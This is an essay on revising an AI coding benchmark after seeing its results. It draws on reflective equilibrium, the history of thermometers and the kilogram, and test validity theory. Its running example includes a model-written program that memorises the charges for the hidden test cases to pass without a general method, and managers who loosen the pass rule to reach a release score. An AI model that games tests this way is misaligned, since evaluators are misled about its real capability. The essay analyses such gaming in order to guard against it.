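Critics complain that words like "adjust" and "agreement" are too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a formal model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences and fixed logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The formal model gives her whole position a score:

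Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

C stands for her current commitments, C₀ for her starting commitments, and T for her theory. A, which the paper calls account, measures how well the theory fits her current commitments. S measures how systematic the theory is, and F measures how faithful she has remained to her starting commitments. The three weights (the αs) can't be negative and must add up to 1.

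Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is a shortfall:

- For account, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't taken a view on. Then divide by the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
- For systematicity, take the number of principles minus one, and divide by the number of sentences that the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
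- For faithfulness, add 1 for every starting commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, and divide by the number of sentences in the pool. New commitments cost nothing.

A small version of the firm's problem shows how much depends on the weights. Let the pool contain four sentences. One is the March rule that every program passing its hidden tests is correct. The other three state that the month program, a currency converter and the parcel program, respectively, are correct. All three programs passed, so the rule implies all three verdicts. At first, the firm accepts the verdicts on the month program and the converter, denies the one on the parcel program, and has no view on the rule.

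The firm could adopt the rule and accept that the parcel program is correct. Its theory then has one principle and fits its revised commitments perfectly, but the firm has reversed one of its starting commitments, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. Or the firm could reject the rule and keep its three original verdicts as its whole theory. That theory is perfectly faithful, but it takes three principles to imply four sentences (the three verdicts and the denial of the rule), so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

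| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.35, 0.05, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and pass the parcel program | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 | 0.9625 |
| Reject the rule and keep the three verdicts | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8625 | 0.9875 |

The weights are in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The firm should pass the parcel program under the first set, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their own examples, and fail it under the second, which puts most of the weight on faithfulness. In each case, no other position the firm could build from the four sentences scores as high.

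Under the first result, the firm passes a program that posts most parcels for free, and under the second, it has no rule for judging the next program. Suppose someone adds a fifth sentence to the pool, the revised rule that a program is correct exactly when it gives the right output on inputs the model hasn't seen. Given how the three programs behave, this rule implies all three of the firm's starting verdicts. A firm that adopts it scores 1 on every measure, so its position ranks highest whatever the weights. A better rule can therefore remove a trade-off that looked unavoidable, but someone has to think of the rule first, because the formal model works with a fixed pool of sentences.

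The firm in the running example had also committed itself to the March rule before it saw any programs. If that commitment is added to the other three, the firm has to reverse one of its starting commitments, either the rule or the verdict on the parcel program. With the first set of weights, the two positions tie for the highest score at 0.996, and the computer procedure breaks such ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that background theories could be added as fixed sentences that neither the theory nor the commitments may contradict. If the firm adds that a program which charges nothing for a sixth parcel is not correct, the revised rule wins.

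The formal model also includes a procedure for reaching equilibrium. The person chooses the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. No step can lower her score, so she must eventually stop. In simulations on a pool of seven sentences, with 500 random sets of starting commitments, the procedure ended at a highest-scoring position 95% of the time. In simulations that varied the weights instead, it did so 88% of the time.

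These figures may not carry over to other problems. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants far more widely. They found that the results depended crucially on the weights and the size of the pool, and drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs. They also examined alternatives to the original measure of systematicity, whose shortcomings include giving full marks to any theory with a single principle, however little that principle implies. The formal model is therefore more useful for seeing what a decision depends on than for making the decision.

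### Objections to the method

Some critics say that reflective equilibrium is uninformative because it tells people to weigh all their reasons and resolve conflicts as best they can, which they would presumably have tried to do anyway. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that this is largely correct, but he points out that the method rules out singling out one class of judgements or principles in advance as already justified. The firm would therefore be wrong to treat either its hidden tests or its engineers' verdicts as beyond question.

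Ben Martin, writing about logic, thinks this goes too far. He defends a rival view on which some judgements, such as those about certain inferences in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision. There may be verdicts like this in testing too. It's hard to think of any discovery that would persuade the firm that a program which never produces any output had correctly calculated the postage. But few disputed cases are so clear, and in the others the method gives the firm little help until the firm brings in facts about customers and programs. The outcome of the parcel example also depends mostly on such facts.

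A more worrying objection is Richard Brandt's complaint in 1985 that the method seemed to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Suppose all the firm's engineers learned to program in the same style and regard any other style as a mistake. They write hidden tests that reject other styles, and they agree with the tests when they read the rejected programs, so their rule and their verdicts are in perfect equilibrium.

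Beisbart and Brun reply that a wide equilibrium requires support from background theories, which can expose such errors. Someone attracted to the gambler's fallacy can learn probability theory, and the firm's customer records might show that programs in other styles work just as well. Background knowledge can also reveal that the judgements themselves are unreliable. In a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, professional philosophers gave different verdicts depending on the order in which they read the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A firm that knew this could shuffle the programs before giving them to its markers. In the formal model, how conservative the method is also depends on the weight given to faithfulness. But none of these corrections happens automatically, and engineers who are content with their test have little reason to check the customer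 records.

The method can also lead to different end states. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get them to converge on a small number of equilibria. They later found that convergence was more likely when members communicated more. Andreas Freivogel studied the same problem using the formal model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun. According to Brun and colleagues, he found that a single person usually, though not always, reached the same end state however she resolved ties. People who started with different views rarely came to agree completely, but their positions moved closer together and contradicted each other less often.

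Defenders reply that evidence often leaves more than one position justified, whatever theory of justification one holds. Beisbart and Brun point to the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each of which does better by some standards and worse by others. This reply is reasonable for philosophers, who can live with disagreement, but less reassuring for the firm. If two versions of its test are equally defensible and the model passes only one, the firm can choose that one.

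Finally, critics say that the method is circular. The firm trusts its hidden tests because they agree with the colleague, and trusts the colleague because she agrees with the hidden tests. A similar circle arises when scientists rely on an instrument to establish the unit in which it measures. Goodman accepted the circle and called it virtuous, but he also thought that coherence can only strengthen credibility that some judgements already have. Catherine Elgin developed this into the view that some commitments must have some credibility apart from their fit with the rest, though never enough to justify them on their own. Otherwise, she warns, people could make their beliefs support each other by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, also require more of a position than coherence.

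*Understanding* (2026), which applies Elgin's work to the assurance of automated systems, says more bluntly that an account which is "merely coherent without being tethered by exemplars is a delusion". Exemplars are actual cases that the account has to accommodate, and a new one can force people to revise it. The colleague's verdict on the parcel program has the independent credibility that Elgin requires, because the colleague can check the sixth parcel against the post office's published prices, which don't depend on the hidden tests or on anyone's opinion of them.

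### Daniels's constraint and the independence condition

Wide equilibrium depends on background theories, but people can invent a background theory to suit the conclusion they want. Daniels therefore added an independence constraint, which requires background theories to support a principle on grounds that are "to some degree independent" of the principle's fit with the judgements it was meant to match. If they don't, the principle has no more support than it would have in a narrow equilibrium.

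The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the constraint with someone who judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts this as a principle. She claims further support from two background theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choices, and the second is that nobody is ever responsible for their choices. Together these support her principle, but her only reason for accepting the second is her original judgement, so she has counted that judgement twice.

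The firm could easily do the same. Suppose its managers are convinced that the model is good enough to release, and they propose counting a program as correct if it passes four of its five hidden tests. They argue that the tests must be too strict, because a model this good would otherwise have scored more than 80. If their conviction is their only evidence that the model is this good, the claim that the tests are too strict gives the conviction no further support.

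For tests, Daniels's constraint becomes the independence condition, which requires a reason for changing a rule beyond the verdict the change would produce. The managers' proposal fails this condition. The new rule for the parcel program meets it, because charging zero for a sixth parcel is wrong whether the model scored 78 or 98.

The condition still allows results to change a test. The parcel program was one of the April results, and nobody would have thought to revise the rule without it. The condition also allows changes that move the score in either direction. Failing the parcel program lowers the firm's score by one point and repairing the four faulty hidden tests raises it by four, and both changes have independent grounds.

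Some of Daniels's critics consider his constraint superfluous. Michael DePaul argued that a person who deliberately constructed her background beliefs from her moral judgements wouldn't be following the method. But people can be misled without cheating, because a principle may happen to fit every judgement they have considered. Similarly, the firm's hidden tests could give the same verdicts as the colleague on all 20 sampled programs because none of them happened to contain the kind of error the tests miss. DePaul's remedy is to consider more cases, while Daniels's is to find an independent reason why the principle should hold. The firm would be wise to do both.

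The independence condition still lets poor reasons through, because it excludes a change only if the desired verdict is the sole ground for it. Suppose the managers find two customers who said that programs passing four tests out of five were easy to fix. That is a real reason to relax the rule, but the managers would probably have thought little of it if the model had already scored 85. Someone who doesn't know the score can better judge how much weight to give two customers. The condition also applies only to the reasons people give for a change, not to how they looked for those reasons. It would therefore allow all four repairs made by the engineer who read only the failures, because he had independent grounds for each.

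### Deriving the criteria from a theory of the capability

The firm might have avoided most of this if it had thought harder in March about what coding ability is. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) proposes that designers derive their criteria from an explicit theory of the capability before they build a benchmark. He thinks letting criteria follow results is dangerous. Every benchmark assumes some theory of what it measures. Developers build systems that score well on it, and the field gradually comes to regard whatever the benchmark detects as the capability itself. This goes beyond the familiar problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, because the field's idea of the capability changes too.

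Reflective equilibrium seems to invite this, since it allows the firm to revise its construct. If the firm adjusted its definition of "coding ability" slightly every year to fit what its latest model did well, each change might look reasonable compared with the year before, but the term could eventually mean little more than passing the firm's tests.

Kalaitzidis's procedure has four steps. Designers specify the capability that someone claims for a system, identify the theoretical assumptions behind the claim, and work out what those assumptions require of the system and its environment. They then check whether the proposed test could distinguish the capability from a simpler substitute. A test fails this check if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it, or if the test can't identify a system that has the mechanism.

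The firm claims that its model can write programs for customers. This assumes that the model can turn a description of a task into a general method that works for cases nobody has listed, such as next week's parcels. The tests must therefore include cases the model hasn't seen. In the fourth step, the firm asks whether a program could pass without such a method. A list of five charges could, if the model knew which five parcels the hidden tests would try. The firm could have found this problem in March without running the model, and nobody could have accused it of adjusting the rule to suit the score.

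Kalaitzidis demonstrates the procedure on a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a human need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might reach human speed by fitting statistical patterns, without learning in the way the proposal describes. In one of the theories the proposal draws on, learning means correcting errors through continuous feedback from the environment. He would test for this by interrupting the feedback and checking whether the system's ability to adapt changes.

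This is an advantage over waiting for results, but the theory of the capability can be wrong. Kalaitzidis identifies several accounts of learning behind the proposal and describes them as partly incompatible. In one, learning is a matter of feedback, in another of competence in a particular social setting, and in a third of active perception in a real environment. These accounts require different tests. His procedure shows what follows from each account but can't establish which is right. He expects researchers who apply it to disagree at times about how to interpret a theory, and he counts such disagreement as a finding rather than a defect.

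The firm's theory could also be mistaken. In March the firm might have reasoned that a programmer works answers out instead of looking them up, and derived a criterion that fails any program containing a list of answers. That criterion comes from an explicit theory and fails the parcel program, but it also fails the month program. The firm would learn from that result that its theory of programming was too narrow.

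Kalaitzidis says that his procedure produces candidate criteria, which researchers still have to validate empirically. He says the whole framework should be rejected if its criteria can't distinguish systems that have the mechanism from those that merely imitate it, or if they do no better at this than standard benchmarks. To show that the framework fails, critics would have to show that standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as its criteria do.

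To run the first of these checks, researchers need a way to tell which systems have the mechanism without relying on the criteria they are checking. For some systems, they can inspect the design. A system cannot learn from feedback if its internal settings never change after training and it keeps no record of past events. For the firm's model, they would have to rely largely on judgements like the colleague's about particular programs, and compare those judgements with the theory. If the two conflicted, they would have to decide which to revise.

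## Measuring instruments corrected by their own readings

Scientists once had a similar problem with thermometers. A mercury thermometer shows only the length of a column of mercury. To turn that length into a temperature, scientists had to know how mercury expands as it warms. The obvious way to find out was to measure the column at several known temperatures, but they couldn't know those temperatures without a thermometer.

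Philosophers call this the coordination problem. As Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains, testing a theory of a quantity takes a reliable way of measuring it, and showing that a measurement is reliable takes a theory of the quantity. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a book about how scientists dealt with the problem in the case of heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes named after the book, gives his version in four steps:

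1. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
3. To do this they need a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. They can't discover or test f by experiment, because they would already have to know X as well as Y.

A thermometer's readings depend on the law its maker assumes for how the liquid expands with temperature. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

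The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. Tal objects that such accounts treat the choice as a mere convenience and neglect the experiments behind it. Nineteenth-century scientists settled on air only after detailed comparisons of thermometers filled with different fluids.

### Finding a temperature that stays the same

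A fixed point is an event that always happens at the same temperature, so anyone can use it to mark a thermometer. NYU lists early proposals, including the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to hold a hand still in.

No thermometer yet had a reliable scale for checking these proposals, so people began with their own sensations. According to Elgin's *Iterative Explication*, investigators set aside the disputed cases and kept the clear ones, such as that winter is colder than summer. They then built thermoscopes, in which a liquid rises or falls to show which of two things is hotter, without giving a number. If a thermoscope agreed with most of the clear cases, investigators could use it to settle some of the disputed ones.

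A thermoscope could also correct the sensations that people had used to check it. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows no difference. People have good reason to trust the thermoscope here, because its readings match their sensations in clear cases and are consistent when their hands disagree.

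Even the best thermometers of the eighteenth century gave readings for boiling water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, although boiling water had seemed a promising fixed point, as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. In 1776 the Royal Society in London set up a committee to deal with the problem. Differences in air pressure accounted for part of it. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found another cause when he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one.

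They made these discoveries with thermometers whose scales depended on boiling water. The thermometers could still reveal a fault in that standard, because a mark made in ordinary boiling water stays in place when the next flask of water gets hotter.

Henry Cavendish, who sat on the committee, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked well. François Marcet found in 1842 that even when water boiled at more than 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. But in the 1880s John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water if the air contains no dust. Scientists had relied on the steam point for a century without knowing that its stability depended on the dust in ordinary air.

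### Regnault's test of agreement

Fixed points set the ends of the thermometer scale but did not show which fluid measured accurately between them. De Luc tested the fluids by mixing hot and cold water. If equal amounts of freezing and boiling water give a mixture halfway between the two temperatures, an accurate thermometer should read halfway. On De Luc's scale of 0 to 80, in a mixture he calculated to be at 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favoured mercury.

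De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton rejected this and argued that the mixtures of hot and cold water must be hotter than De Luc thought. A rival theory of heat implied that they must be cooler. To settle the dispute, scientists would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, which was whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. If two of them give different readings in the same place, at least one is wrong, whichever theory of heat is true. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass with an air thermometer:

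| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal (°C) | Mercury in ordinary glass (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the highest temperature, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees, so temperature could not be defined simply as "what a mercury thermometer reads". When Regnault varied the density of the air in his air thermometers, their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

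Regnault's air thermometer awkwardly contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result, and that mercury was fairly reliable at the temperatures involved. Chang also points out that Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, which they did.

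The test makes very few assumptions, mainly that a thing has only one temperature at a time, but for the same reason it can't establish very much. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test and disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. He also didn't show that air expands evenly. If it expanded unevenly, all his air thermometers could have been wrong together.

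Better evidence came later from William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), who used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits him and James Joule with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes.

### When a series of corrections makes progress

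Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a system of knowledge that they know may be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. He compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses through those same glasses.

This offers an answer to an old puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought people could solve only by begging the question. We have to know which verdicts are true to know which procedures are good, but we need a good procedure to know which verdicts are true. Elgin replies that Chisholm treats both the procedures and the verdicts as fixed. The people who built the first thermoscope checked it against clear cases, not against the verdicts it had just delivered, and then used it on unclear ones. They could then use the larger stock of clear cases to build a more sensitive instrument, a process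 Elgin calls a spiral instead of a circle.

When Daniel Fahrenheit mixed two liquids to find the temperature of the mixture, the vessel warmed or cooled the liquid slightly. To prevent this, he had to start with the vessel at the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests correcting the error by starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the experiment.

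Suppose the correct answer is 60°C, the vessel starts at 50°C, and its temperature counts for a tenth of the result. The first mixture comes out at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59°C. With the vessel at 59°C, the next comes out at 59.9°C, and the one after that at 59.99°C, so the results approach the correct answer without the experimenter having to know it in advance.

But suppose the thermometer always reads two degrees too high. The successive readings are then 61, 61.9 and 61.99, and they settle on 62 just as smoothly. Repeating the experiment removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's, because the experimenter uses the same thermometer every time. Convergence in a series of corrections is therefore no evidence that the final value is correct.

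Chang doesn't think truth can serve as the test of progress, since nobody can inspect the true temperature and compare it with the reading. According to NYU, he counts a change as progress if it improves some feature that scientists generally value in knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency, scope or simplicity. This standard is usable, but an experimenter whose readings settle ever more precisely on 62 could claim progress in at least one respect.

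In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) sets a stricter standard. He thinks measurement succeeds when repeated readings become more precise and methods with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same number. One example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin worked it out from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan, for whom that jittering was only a source of noise, got a similar value from the electric charge on drops of oil. Early results from different methods often agreed only on the number of digits, but by 2014 physicists were measuring the constant to nine significant figures. Scientists can redraw a category to fit an awkward case, but they can't choose how closely two measurements agree, so it's hard to see how they could have achieved this unless there was something stable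 to measure.

In the mixing experiment, a second thermometer that worked on a different principle would probably not also read two degrees too high, so the experimenter would notice the error. The French physicist Claude Pouillet made a similar check when he measured the freezing point of mercury. He used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of two metals, and they all gave about −40°C.

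Even this kind of agreement can't test an assumption that every method shares. Isaac points out that all the measurements of Avogadro's constant assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement supports the number but doesn't support the existence of particles in the same way. Methods that agree can also be individually weak. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU, Chang judges each of those methods to have been as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other, which was a good reason to prefer them provided they had not all gone wrong for the same reason.

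### The kilogram that could not change

From 1889 until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one particular cylinder of platinum and iridium. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept the cylinder in a strongroom near Paris with six official copies, and many countries had their own copies.

Scientists compared the cylinder with its copies several times. By around 1990, the copies had gained an average of roughly 50 micrograms relative to the cylinder over a century, or 50 parts in a billion. The cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had become heavier. If the cylinder had in fact lost 50 micrograms, then the official mass of everything else had increased, even for objects that had not changed.

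The comparisons measured only differences, so they could not show whether the cylinder or its copies had changed. Because they were all made of the same alloy, they might also have drifted together, and no comparison among them could have revealed that.

*Reflective Equilibria in Metrology?* (Schlaudt, 2016) explains why such a small drift mattered. If scientists can compare two masses to one part in a million, but the unit may vary by one part in 100,000, the unit limits the precision of their results. As instruments improved, the unit was therefore no longer stable enough.

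Schlaudt reads the reform as a case of reflective equilibrium. In his account, units are the general rules, and the practice of measuring takes the place of judgements about cases. Scientists revised the rule when it no longer matched what they could do. The new rule also affected the practice, because once the cylinder no longer defined the kilogram, its mass became uncertain, and so did the mass of every weight that laboratories had checked against it. Some critics of the reform warned that calibration laboratories could lose their accreditation as a result.

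The reformers wanted to define the kilogram by fixing the value of a constant of nature, and they considered the Planck constant and the Avogadro constant. The Planck constant relates the energy of light to its frequency, and scientists can connect it to mass with a watt balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. They measured the Avogadro constant by working out the number of atoms in a sphere of silicon. At the end of 2014 the two approaches still gave inconsistent values, and the reform was put off until 2018. The results then agreed closely enough for governments to adopt a definition based on the Planck constant, which took effect in May 2019.

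As Schlaudt describes it, much of the dispute was over when a new technique is mature enough to support a rule. Some scientists wanted to go ahead because they expected the technology to be ready soon. Others insisted on experiments that already worked. A few rejected the whole plan because it depended on machines that only specialists could run. One of them, Theodore Hill, preferred a definition based on carbon, since anyone could then make a rough kilogram by cutting a carbon cube about 8.11 centimetres on each side. Schlaudt rejects Hill's argument because the system is meant to meet the needs of very precise measurement, which a home-made cube would not meet.

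The cautious party's demand was reasonable, but a long record of use could not have met it. Precision is said to improve tenfold every decade, so by the time a technique had such a record, it would be outdated. Schlaudt argues that scientists must rely partly on physical theory to justify their confidence, and that any new definition is a kind of bet on future physics. Waiting for two very different experiments to agree made the new definition much less risky.

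The reform also easily meets the independence condition, because the reformers proposed it to replace an unstable standard, not to make a particular object pass a test. They chose the value of the constant so that the new kilogram matched the old one as closely as they could measure, and a shop's scales were as accurate after the change as before. Revising the firm's coding test, by contrast, has practical consequences, because a correction of two points changes whether the firm may release its model.

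### The experimenters' regress

People could tell hot from cold before they had thermometers, but physicists have less to start from when they don't know whether the thing they are looking for is there. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory had picked up gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

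The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but physicists needed a good detector to know whether the right result was waves or no waves. Weber, who had reported waves, and his critics, who had found none, could therefore each call the other's detectors poor because of their results. Collins concluded that physicists had settled the dispute partly through social means, such as judgements about whom to trust, and not by experiments alone.

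The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument by testing it on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics sent small pulses of energy into their bars, and the detectors registered them. The critics' way of analysing the data also picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. This is evidence that a lack of sensitivity was not why the critics found no waves.

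Weber replied that real gravitational waves might not resemble the calibration pulses. Collins argued more generally that calibration assumes the artificial signal is enough like the unknown one. Franklin's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on the pulses alone. Some critics also applied Weber's analysis method to their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also reported signals that reached his detector and another laboratory's at the same moment, but because of a time-zone error, the recordings he had matched were about four hours apart. Physicists could recognise that mistake without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, much as Regnault could reject mercury thermometers without knowing how air expands.

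### What a coding test lacks by comparison

The firm has no equivalent of freezing water for its coding test, because no model's coding ability is known to within two points, the margin by which the firm's model fell short of release. Any sensible test should rank a model that usually writes working programs above one that never does. But a test that gets such clear cases right is only a thermoscope, and a threshold of 80 requires something closer to a thermometer. The firm has no reason to think that going from 78 to 80 represents the same gain in ability as going from 48 to 50.

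The firm could borrow Franklin's method. Before running the model, its engineers could write some programs they know to be correct and others with known faults, and run the hidden tests on both. A correct program that listed invoices with the same date in any order would have exposed the faulty invoice test in March. But the engineers can plant only the faults they think of. They might well have overlooked a program that memorises the charges for five parcels, and the hidden tests would then have passed the calibration and still accepted the model's program. Collins identified this weakness, and it is worse for a new model, whose mistakes may not resemble those of earlier models or of people.

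The firm could also apply Regnault's test by having the same engineers write another 100 tasks in the same way and comparing the model's scores. If it scored 78 on one set and 86 on the other, the firm would know that its tasks were not precise enough for a threshold of 80. If it scored 78 on both, the two sets could still share a fault, just as air thermometers can agree with each other and share a fault because they all contain air.

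To detect a shared fault, the firm needs instruments that work differently from one another. A second benchmark of short programming tasks with hidden tests would add little, because it would probably leave out the same parts of a programmer's job. The firm would learn more by comparing its benchmark scores with the judgements of engineers who read the programs and with records of what happened when customers used them. If all three gave the same ranking of several models, the agreement would be hard to explain unless they were measuring something real.

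If the three disagreed, the firm would be in a harder position than Regnault. He could treat disagreement as a sign of error because a thing has only one temperature at a time, but the firm can't assume that a model has only one level of coding ability. A model might be very good at short, well-specified tasks and poor at repairing other people's code, so two tests could give it very different scores and both be accurate. Tal has a similar doubt about well-being questionnaires, where repeated refinement may never produce a single standard because people also have to decide, partly on ethical grounds, what should count as well-being. The firm would likewise have to decide which kinds of programming matter to its customers before it could say which instrument was wrong.

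## Revalidating psychological and educational tests after use

Psychologists have the same problem as the firm when they test for intelligence or anxiety, because nobody can look up how anxious a person really is. Many psychologists chose a criterion, such as teachers' opinions of their pupils, and called a test valid if its scores agreed with that criterion. But a teacher may be a worse judge than the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it tended to agree with schoolteachers and would otherwise have discarded. By the 1950s, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and asked what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's schoolwork. People had similarly come to trust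 thermometers over their own sense of heat.

### What a failed prediction counts against

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. If agreement with a criterion doesn't make a test valid, researchers can instead validate it by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

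In their example, a test's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation if the scores also match an established anxiety scale and other students' ratings of how tense each person is, but are almost unrelated to social class or career aims.

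The firm might predict that customers will complain less about models with higher scores. Suppose a model that scores 85 then draws more complaints than an older one that scored 75. The test may not measure coding ability. The theory behind the prediction may be wrong, for instance because customers mostly complain about how a model explains its code, or the comparison may have been poor, perhaps because customers gave the newer model harder jobs. The firm can't tell from the complaints alone which explanation is right, so it has to consider how much other evidence supports the test and the theory.

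Cronbach and Meehl required researchers who revise a test or a theory to check the new version on fresh data, because the revision may be fitted to peculiarities of the first sample. They applied this rule even to a new way of scoring an old test. Taken literally, it would stop the firm from relying on any rescoring of the April programs. That seems too strict for the invoice task, because the repair follows from the task description and not from a pattern in the results. The rule is better suited to the managers' proposal to accept programs that pass four out of five hidden tests. The managers would have to show, using programs other than the April ones, that such programs are useful to customers.

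This kind of validation is never finished, because a network always implies predictions that nobody has checked. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Validating a use instead of a test

Cronbach and Meehl also noted that researchers don't validate a test, only a principle for drawing inferences from it. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later made this idea central to their theories. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that Messick treated validity as a judgement about what scores mean and how people use them. Evidence for that judgement includes the content of the questions, how people arrive at their answers, and the consequences of testing. Kane asked testers to set out the whole argument from score to decision as a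 series of inferences and to support each one.

The firm's argument has at least four steps: the hidden tests mark programs correctly, the 100 tasks represent the larger set the firm could have written, a model that solves such tasks can do customers' jobs, and a model with 80 points is good enough to sell. The faulty invoice test affects only the first step. If customers start asking for a different kind of program, the third step may fail. A test can therefore lose its validity without changing, which is the main reason to keep validating it after it comes into use.

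Three American organisations for psychology and educational measurement, AERA, APA and NCME, have jointly published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, most recently in English in 2014. One of its rules, which the California State Personnel Board quotes in its manual on selecting staff, requires anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use, "collecting new evidence if necessary". If the firm wanted to use its coding scores to decide whether a model could write dangerous malware, its evidence about customers' invoices would not be enough.

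The 2014 edition also treats changes to the test, the theory behind it or even the construct as an expected result of validation, and requires testers to then validate the revised interpretation. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* tells developers and users to look quickly for improvements when the evidence doesn't support the claims people make for a test, and to start over only in rare cases.

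### Questions that stop working as intended

One of several routine checks on tests in use looks for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Suppose 60% of boys and 50% of girls get a mathematics question right. These particular boys may be better at mathematics, so testers compare boys and girls who have the same total score. If 70% of boys with 30 points get the question right but only 50% of girls with 30 points do, and the gap is similar at other totals, something besides mathematical ability is probably affecting the answers. Perhaps the question assumes knowledge of a sport that more boys follow.

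The method has the same weakness as Regnault's comparison of air thermometers, because the total score comes from the test being checked. If most of the questions unfairly favoured boys, a girl with 30 points would usually be better at mathematics than a boy with 30 points. A fair question would then appear to favour girls.

Questions can also become easier over time, which testers call item drift. They check whether more people get a question right than in earlier years, while similar people do no better on the rest of the test. The question may have leaked, or schools may have started teaching the topic well. The psychologist Harold Gulliksen, whom Cronbach and Meehl cite, suggested a way to tell whether coaching undermines a test. The test still measures what it should if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve.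 If a model's developer trained it on tasks like the firm's, the firm could likewise check whether customers' results improved as much as the score did.

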